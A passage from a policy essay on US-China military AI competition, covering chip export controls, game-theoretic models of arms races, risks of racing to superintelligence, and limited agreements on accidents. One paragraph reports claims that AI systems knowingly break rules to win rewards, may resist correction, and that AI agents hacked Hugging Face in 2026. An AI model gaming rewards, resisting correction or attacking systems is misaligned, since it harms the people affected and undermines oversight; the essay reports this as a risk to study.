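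Far fewer chips seem to have reached the mainland, largely because Beijing restricted imports. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were awaiting Chinese approval in Hong Kong. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

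### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips can still rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, tries to close this gap. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, including subsidiaries of Chinese parents. The bureau will consider applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

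Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips or more. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work among several data centres that function as one, because their computing power is added together.

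The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. But the rule also loosened controls by formally abolishing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a special export classification for model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Dodge and Hochberg want controls on software as well as hardware, so they would probably regard this as a gap.

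Within a year, Washington allowed chip sales to China and then tried to restrict remote access to chips. Reuters reports that the decision to allow sales followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the bureau had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Denying China chips may not require its agreement, but it does require American governments to hold the same position for years despite opposition from companies that lose money by it.

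### How much smuggling there is

Smugglers can buy chips through a company in a third country and give the seller a false destination. Fortune (2026) reported in March that American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors say he and two others sent servers through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

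The best available estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It counts them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100 chip. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of all China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a separate sign of possible smuggling in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

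These figures weaken the claim that controls keep American chips out of China, and Ferguson concludes that the controls have long failed. But even leaky controls can make a large difference to how much computing power China has. Smuggling is expensive and risky, and Chinese companies would hardly have relied on it so heavily if they could get enough chips in other ways. If Epoch's median is right, China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the 879,000 approved chips, each at least as powerful as an H100, would have raised that total by more than 40 per cent.

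### What the PLA wants from American chips

Denying China chips matters militarily only if chips there help the PLA. Huang has argued that they do not, because the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American technology. McFaul and Bresnick, who study the PLA's procurement requests at CSET, disagree. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

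In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which American rules forbid selling to China without a licence, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2024, another unit asked for time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer particular Nvidia chips. Renting computing time lets the military use such chips without importing them.

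The PLA also benefits indirectly from American-designed chips by using Chinese commercial models trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for DeepSeek models to help command groups of uncrewed vehicles, analyse flight paths and support "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". McFaul and Bresnick argue that controls that slow the companies making these models also slow the military that uses them.

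The indirect route is the better argument for export controls, because they are unlikely to stop a laboratory from getting sixteen chips but can much more easily hold back a company that needs tens of thousands. McFaul and Bresnick cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips, and many of the requests require Chinese technology. Controls also do little to limit military software that doesn't need a frontier model.

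### How long a lead lasts

The American lead in chips is far larger than the lead in models. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best American ones by months. Dodge and Hochberg say that independent estimates put the "half-life" of the West's industrial chokepoints at five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten. But that estimate covers factories and tools, while an army in a war would benefit from the models and weapons that the factories make possible.

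A large lead in chips can produce only a small lead in models because knowledge spreads more easily than hardware. One way it spreads is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly used Western models this way. Smuggled and rented chips narrow the gap further. A follower also needs only enough computing power to train a good model, which is far less than the leader's total.

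Supporters of denial reply that chips remain essential after training. Every copy of a model needs computing power to run, so the country with more chips can put more copies to work finding flaws in networks, sorting intelligence or planning strikes. Ferguson expects future wars to involve huge drone forces directed by AI models in large data centres. In such a war, two countries with equally good models could have very unequal forces. This argument is strong for cyber operations and planning, but it applies less to drones that carry small models on board in case an enemy jams their radio links.

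A lead of a few months may also matter more if AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI, since the leader could then pull further ahead. Nobody knows whether the gap would grow or the follower would keep copying each advance. For now, a lead of months helps only a military that can adopt new models within months. Hegseth's order to field them within 30 days makes sense on this view, whatever its risks.

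### Whether denial makes China stronger or war more likely

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. Beijing has issued guidance to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips, and the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market when the first licensed H200s arrived in August 2026.

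The events of 2026 do not quite fit this argument, however. When Washington offered to sell chips, Beijing held them in Hong Kong, so it apparently wants independence even when the United States is willing to sell. The controls since 2022 may have hardened that aim, but lifting them did not reverse it. Feith can also reply that China has not yet achieved independence. Huawei's newest chip in his account, the Ascend 950PR, still lags behind the H100 of 2022. Epoch AI found in an analysis of 2025 production that Huawei's chips had many defects and were scattered among too many developers for the largest training runs.

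Even on Dodge and Hochberg's estimate, the advantage fades within a decade or two. The United States could then face a China with its own chip industry, fewer commercial ties to lose and no agreements on military AI. Dodge and Hochberg do not explain what Washington should do then. A supporter could say Washington should use the intervening years to build a stronger position, but that would be an argument for negotiating later, not for refusing arms control altogether.

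Denying China chips could also make war more likely. China has less reason to protect Taiwan's chip factories if it cannot buy what they make, and a government that expects to fall permanently behind may prefer to fight early. But Dodge and Hochberg argue that China is already planning to invade Taiwan for political reasons, so selling it better chips would only help it fight. There is little direct evidence for either claim. China has not attacked Taiwan since the controls began, but that could be because chips have little to do with the decision.

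### Where China is ahead

The claim that limits would favour China because it is behind does not fit drones. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while the Pentagon's plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. Most of China's are civilian, but factories that make millions of small drones could be very useful in a war. Ferguson also says China leads the world in swarm-control software, although his evidence includes light shows, where nobody tries to jam or shoot down the drones.

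If limits favour the country that is behind, the United States should be interested in a limit on armed drone swarms, and China should resist it. Dodge and Hochberg do not consider this case. They could still argue from their other premises that China would cheat, or that nobody could tell a legal drone from an illegal one when the difference is in its software. Ferguson's answer is to build a Western drone industry that works closely with AI developers and combat units, with factories in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to add capacity.

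Ferguson discloses that he has investments in Nvidia and many AI companies, but he blames technology companies for weakening the export controls. He also disagrees with other opponents of arms control. Dodge and Hochberg think the United States can stay ahead by denying China chips, while Ferguson thinks China already has a self-sustaining technology industry and that the West's more urgent problem is its own obsolete armed forces.

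## The case that racing endangers both countries

Dodge and Hochberg think a lead over China makes the United States safer. Other analysts think trying to get ahead makes both countries less safe, because each one's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. This is the security dilemma applied to AI. It depends only on some of the dangers of haste falling on both countries, not on China being harmless or trustworthy.

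### What haste does to weapons

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre gives poison gas as an example of a competition that left everyone worse off. He writes that Germany took up chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a significant advantage.

Scharre worries about poor testing as well as faster combat. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition before that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

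No foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft than the Osprey, so armed forces evidently cut corners even without a race. A race would add to the pressure to do so, which would not disappear if the race ended. Officers also have reason to test weapons, because they do not want ones that fail or hit their own side. But nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, and Scharre fears that officials in a hurry will persuade themselves that it is low. By treating testing as a "blocker", Hegseth sends the kind of message Scharre warned against.

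### Two ways to describe the choice

Whether the two countries can escape such a competition depends on what each would gain by racing while the other holds back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this situation. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

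In a prisoner's dilemma, each country prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, but would most like to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is the better choice for the United States in either case, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

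In a stag hunt, each country does better if both show restraint than if it alone races. The name comes from Rousseau's story, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the best choice depends on what the other country will do. Suppose the United States believes China will show restraint with probability p. On average, restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is better when 1 + 3p > 2 + p, so the United States should show restraint if it is more than 50 per cent confident that China will.

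That threshold depends on the payoffs. If showing restraint alone were a catastrophe worth −7 instead of 1, the United States would have to be more than 90 per cent confident that China would also show restraint. Jervis made the same point about the cost of being cheated.

Arms control has to work differently in each game. In a stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat if it expects the other to comply, so arms control has to make each confident that the other will. Public commitments, regular talks between officers and visible changes in behaviour might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence does not help, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. An agreement then has to change the payoffs by exposing violations quickly and leaving the violator worse off. If the other side noticed within weeks and started racing too, the cheater's payoff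 would soon fall from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it had under mutual restraint.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that rivals face a prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as capable people. They think supporters of racing, who tend to hold this view, overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook how much racing encourages the opponent to race.

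*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that, if so, the race itself could start a war between great powers, and the winner could lose control of what it built. It therefore calls the situation a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

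A shared danger does not always lead rivals to show restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper, presents a model in which competitors race however large the catastrophe would be, provided that coming first brings a big enough advantage. A government that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway gains little safety by holding back.

For most military AI, whether the competition resembles a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the use. Neither country would gain much from being the only one whose software could launch nuclear weapons, so the choice to allow it looks like a stag hunt. But a navy that alone could track the other's submarines would gain a great deal in a war, so submarine detection looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement about it would need much stricter checks.

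### A model of cutting corners

In the payoff tables, racing is a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how much safety each competitor would give up. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

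The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a level of 0.8 means a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

To derive the result for two teams that know each other's capability, let D be the leader's advantage in capability and s the safety it chooses. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − D. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The follower therefore stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader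 wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The follower has nothing to gain by overtaking, because its expected payoff is 0.2 either way (0.5 × 0.4 if it stays behind, 0.5 − 0.3 if it overtakes). If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can choose full safety and the risk disappears, although neither team's capability has changed. If enmity stays at 0.6 and the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 83 per cent.

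Both sides of the debate over chip export controls can use this formula. A larger lead makes the leader more careful, which is an argument for denying China chips. But export controls may also increase enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the chance of disaster would still be 50 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the risk is lowest when no team knows its own capabilities or its rivals'. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This finding is a problem for arms control, which usually relies on openness. However, two countries could share their safety measures without revealing how advanced their systems are, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can also damage trust.

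*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to test a remedy in which companies promise in advance to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. In the example above, a promise to give away half would cut the effective enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 and remove the risk, if both teams valued the donation as highly as winning the prize themselves. It is hard to see how governments could share a military advantage this way. Even among companies, Bova and colleagues note, the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

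The model leaves out a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications, including equal enmity among all the teams and a race that jumps straight to its outcome. There is only one prize, so a follower cannot catch up later by copying the winner. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although in practice a more reliable weapon is often a better one. Teams cannot start a war, inspect a rival or sign an agreement, and no team hates another enough to prefer a disaster to the other's success.

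These assumptions suit a single, extremely powerful AI much better than drones or targeting software, whose failures could kill many people but would not leave both countries with nothing. For most military AI, the useful result is that small leads and strong hostility both encourage cutting corners. The percentages are illustrations and do not estimate any real risk.

### Three dangers of racing to superintelligence

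In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks being overtaken by its rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI it builds.

At most one country can win such a race, and it might not be the United States. Arbel and Tokson give an example of how quickly a lead can shrink. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads can last for decades in fields such as advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. But they think a country could win permanently in military AI only by conquering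 its rival, crippling the rival's research for good or threatening it into submission.

A race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, a danger that researchers have begun to study in experiments. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each country might go to war believing it would win. A government that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Taiwan is already a possible cause of war, and its chip factories would raise the stakes in an AI race.

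Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would launch such a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country would be extremely dangerous. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. Fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could also make leaders quicker to fire.

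An AI race, unlike earlier arms races, carries the risk of losing control of the technology itself. AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend and resist correction. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems already knowingly break rules to obtain the rewards they learned to seek, and cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

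Racing would make this danger worse by leaving less time for safety research, drawing money and staff away from it, and making it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The least careful competitor could also determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

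Some people who take the danger seriously still support racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to make its systems safe, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. In his memorandum, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, which is evidence against the second assumption, at least for the military.

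Rendall and colleagues doubt that international limits on superintelligence would hold in the long run and put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because each country was safer if the other's weapons were secure. A method for keeping AI under control might be worth sharing with a rival for the same reason. Unlike permissive action links, however, it could also make the rival's AI more useful in war, because armed forces are more willing to rely on systems they can control.

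Loss of control on this scale would require AI well beyond what armed forces use today, but racing could lead to war without such advances, because automated weapons and uncertainty about the balance of forces already exist.

### Whether the two countries are racing

Scharre shares many of these worries but rejects the term "arms race". He expects AI's larger effects to come through the economy, as those of industrial technology did. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, and military power followed wealth.

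He told Rodriguez that the hard part for armed forces is learning to use the technology. The leading American laboratories may be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, but that advantage "means nothing" if the American military is five or ten years behind its own country's laboratories.

If Scharre is right, denying China chips helps American forces less than its supporters hope, unless the Pentagon can meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models. A contest over adoption is not necessarily safer than an arms race. One way to get ahead is to field systems sooner, and Scharre fears that militaries will take shortcuts to do so.

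Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, goes further. In a passage quoted in the 2025 paper *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he writes that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but he finds the strong version of the story almost only in the West. In his view, the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies, and many of the people who promote the story stand to profit from it.

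Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Wang, whose company Scale AI had contracts with the Pentagon, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement he paid for that "America Must Win the AI War".

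A commercial motive is a good reason to want better evidence than a company's word, though it does not make the company's claim false. Most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also concerns AGI, whereas the thousands of PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues collected show that the military competition is real. A government racing in secret would not say so in a public plan. Still, Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

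Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" because it could be self-fulfilling. The stag hunt shows how this might happen. If each country were 60 per cent confident that the other would hold back, both would do so. If speeches about winning lowered that confidence to 40 per cent, both would race, even though neither had changed its aims. In a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would race regardless of the speeches.

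There is a little direct evidence that such talk matters. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

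### What military spending shows

Scharre's claim that there is no arms race depends heavily on spending figures. His estimate that AI spending is roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget comes from a Bloomberg count that was a few years old when he cited it in October 2025, and he says the Pentagon has no good figure of its own. The result also depends on what is counted. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024, well below the $5 billion that Scharre used for 2020.

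Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027. The group, which develops drones and other uncrewed systems, received $225.9 million the year before. The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the current budget.

Some of the group's roughly 240-fold increase probably reflects a change in accounting. According to Task & Purpose, $53.6 billion of the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance, which the Pentagon is bringing under common oversight for the first time. The total for drones and defences against them is a better measure of actual growth. ExecutiveGov puts it at more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level.

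The group's $54.6 billion would be 3.6 per cent of the request, and the wider drone total about 5 per cent. Neither figure measures military AI. Human pilots still fly many drones remotely, and defences against drones include ordinary guns and jammers. But the drone figures also leave out most software for intelligence, cyber operations and office work, and DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon listed AI and data infrastructure as a separate priority. If Congress provides the money, 1 per cent will probably be too low.

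But the request does not guarantee that the money will be spent. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the group's funding was in the Pentagon's base budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moved nearly $69 billion into the regular budget for drones and many other programmes, which the administration had asked to fund with one-time money.

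The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that if reconciliation fails, the department would have to decide how many "exquisite weapons" to give up for "low-cost autonomous weapons" (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Spending on autonomy could then rise sharply while the total budget hardly changed.

Wallace's test is spending growth above 10 per cent a year, and the requested 42 per cent increase far exceeds that. But a single year's request doesn't establish a trend, and much of the increase would pay for munitions, ships and other things that have little to do with AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the committee's version of the budget at 3.22 per cent of the American economy, substantially below the Cold War average.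 For Wallace's test to be met, China's spending would have to jump as well.

The evidence on China is much poorer. Beijing's announced defence budget grew by a little over 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold, and the announced figure omits some military spending. No reliable public total exists for Chinese military AI spending. McFaul and colleagues counted AI contracts with published prices worth about $270 million a year, which excludes classified work. By contrast, Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company stood to gain from a larger Pentagon AI budget, and no independent estimate supports his claim.

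Higher spending would also not prove that the two countries were reacting to each other. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up competition in military AI, because they show what new weapons can do and spread knowledge of how to use them. The war in Ukraine may have driven the American drone programme as much as anything the PLA has built. Scharre's conclusion is therefore less secure for the United States than it was in 2021, and there is too little evidence to test it properly for China.

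### Whether arms races lead to war

Political scientists have used records of past disputes to test the link between arms races and war, and they disagree about the results. Wallace's 1979 article, *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had divided the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so a few large wars supplied most of his cases. In 1983, Paul Diehl combined such cases and used a simpler measure of military build-ups. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that ten of the thirteen wars in his data began without such a build-up. Susan Sample compared the two approaches in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and again found a link between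 build-ups and war, though it appeared much weaker where nuclear weapons were present.

These studies start from disputes that have already broken out, so they cannot show how many disputes a build-up prevented. It is also hard to separate the effect of weapons from the effect of hostility, because countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm. A build-up by both the United States and China would therefore be a warning sign, but it is unclear how much it would add to the danger already posed by their rivalry. Nuclear weapons may make both governments more cautious, but they would also make a war far more destructive if that caution failed. Because all three researchers measured arms races by military spending, their results are of little help in judging a competition in software that barely changes a country's budget.

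## The case for limited agreements on accidents and human control

Some dangers of military AI, such as one drone ship ramming another by mistake, exist whether or not the United States and China are in an arms race. Supporters of limited agreements would let both countries keep competing, but with a few rules about accidents and about which decisions humans must make.

Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of CNAS make this case in *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing. They expect the two countries to remain "fierce rivals" and think talks could, at best, keep AI from causing a crisis and help leaders stop one from getting worse. They consider military AI the easiest AI issue for the two governments to discuss because both want to avoid an unintended war. On other AI issues, the countries' companies compete for markets and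 their governments disagree about China's surveillance of dissidents.

Rivals have less reason to cheat on rules about accidents than on a cap on weapons, because neither gains from an accidental collision. But a navy may still have some reason to cheat if it wants to discourage foreign patrols by making encounters feel risky.

### How the measures would work

Many of the proposals date from *AI and International Stability* (2021), in which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre listed confidence-building measures for military AI.

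A hotline is meant to let one side quickly tell the other that an incident is not an attack. A 2024 article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes a scenario in which an American drone in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm. The American military might then want to tell the PLA that the drone's behavior is unintended.

The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a secure, round-the-clock channel for short messages in fixed formats. With a fixed format, a duty officer can report the time, place and type of an incident without drafting a diplomatic note. Al-Sayed thinks that agreeing on the formats would also make governments work out technical and organisational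 questions they have so far avoided.

A hotline is of little use if the two sides disagree about what to report. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren therefore propose a permanent body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for notification and review incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. For accidents involving physical weapons, they would adapt that agreement and other military channels, including the defence telephone link.

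Marking uncrewed vessels would help a ship's crew tell whether anyone is aboard an unfamiliar vessel. The international collision rules already require a vessel that cannot manoeuvre to show two red lights at night, one above the other. Another light or a radio signal could show that a vessel has no crew, or that it has lost contact with its operator. A government could also give notice of the dates and area of a swarm test. But marking would show an enemy which vessels it can seize or sink without killing anyone, so navies would probably stop marking them in a war.

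Horowitz and Scharre also suggested an agreement on encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The United States and China have had rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014, but they wrote them with crews in mind. It is unclear whether a drone boat counts as a warship, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as, among other things, "manned by a crew". The rules would also have to be more exact, because a captain can judge a safe distance, but programmers have to specify the distance, which way to turn and what to do if the radio link fails.

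To exchange testing standards, each military would describe how it tests its systems without handing over code or results. For example, the two sides could explain how long a drone boat must operate with its signals jammed before it enters service, and how many failures would keep it out. This might reassure each side that the other's weapons are unlikely to attack by mistake, though it might also make those weapons more effective. The United States may find it awkward to promote testing standards while Hegseth calls testing a "blocker".

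A ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons is the easiest of these measures to state, but it covers only the choice of a response. After a satellite detects a possible launch, software could still classify the object, predict where it will land, recommend a response and transmit the order. Stokes and Remler want experts from both countries to work out what human control would mean in practice. Horowitz and Scharre would also ban uncrewed aircraft and vessels that carry nuclear weapons, because one could lose contact with its operators while armed. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports proposals to require human control over major cyberattacks as well.

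### A collision near Taiwan

Stokes and Remler ask what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with another's. Suppose an American drone boat is patrolling east of Taiwan and a Chinese one is following it. The American boat loses its satellite link and turns back towards the Chinese one. If each is travelling at 30 knots, they cover the last kilometre between them in about 32 seconds. That is too little time to prevent a collision by telephone, so any rule meant to prevent it must already be in the boats' software.

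The nearest crewed warships, an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate, are each 40 nautical miles from the wreckage. At 25 knots, they would need 96 minutes to reach it.

| Time | Without agreed rules | With agreed rules |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The American boat loses its link and turns without any signal | The American boat signals that it has lost its operator and slows down, and the Chinese boat tries to keep a kilometre away |
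| 02:05 | The boats collide | The boats probably miss each other, but suppose a steering fault causes a collision anyway |
| 02:15 | Each headquarters suspects that the other side rammed its boat, and sends a warship | The American duty officer reports when the link failed and that nobody ordered an attack |
| 03:50 | The two warships meet in the dark and compete for the wreckage | The warships keep an agreed distance, and each side recovers its own boat |
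| Weeks later | Each government publishes its own version | Officers compare radar tracks and correct the rules |

Each navy would want the wreckage because it could hold the other's sensors and software. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone off the Philippines while the ship operating it was nearby. China returned the drone five days later. Nobody was hurt, but the same dispute could be much more dangerous near Taiwan in a tense week. In the example, the collision destroys only machines, and the greatest danger comes at 03:50, when armed crews meet.

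The rules would not help if one side rammed the other on purpose and then reported an accident. A message should reassure its recipient less the more easily an attacker could send the same one. Suppose Chinese commanders think there is a 70 per cent chance that the collision was an accident. If the Americans would report an accident after every real one and after 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, their report raises that chance only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 74 per cent.

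Now suppose the report must include details that China can check against its own radar records, so that only 20 per cent of deliberate attackers could send a convincing one. A convincing report then raises the chance that the incident was an accident to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why what the report must contain matters more than having a telephone line.

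### The cyber pledge of 2015

The two countries had already tried a limited agreement on computer spying. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The agreement did not restrict spying for other purposes, including spying on each other's armed forces.

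The security company FireEye later recorded a sharp decline in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups. However, the decline began in 2014, the year before the pledge, when American prosecutors charged five PLA officers with stealing commercial secrets. Washington was also threatening sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit. It is hard to tell how much of the decline came from the pledge rather than this pressure.

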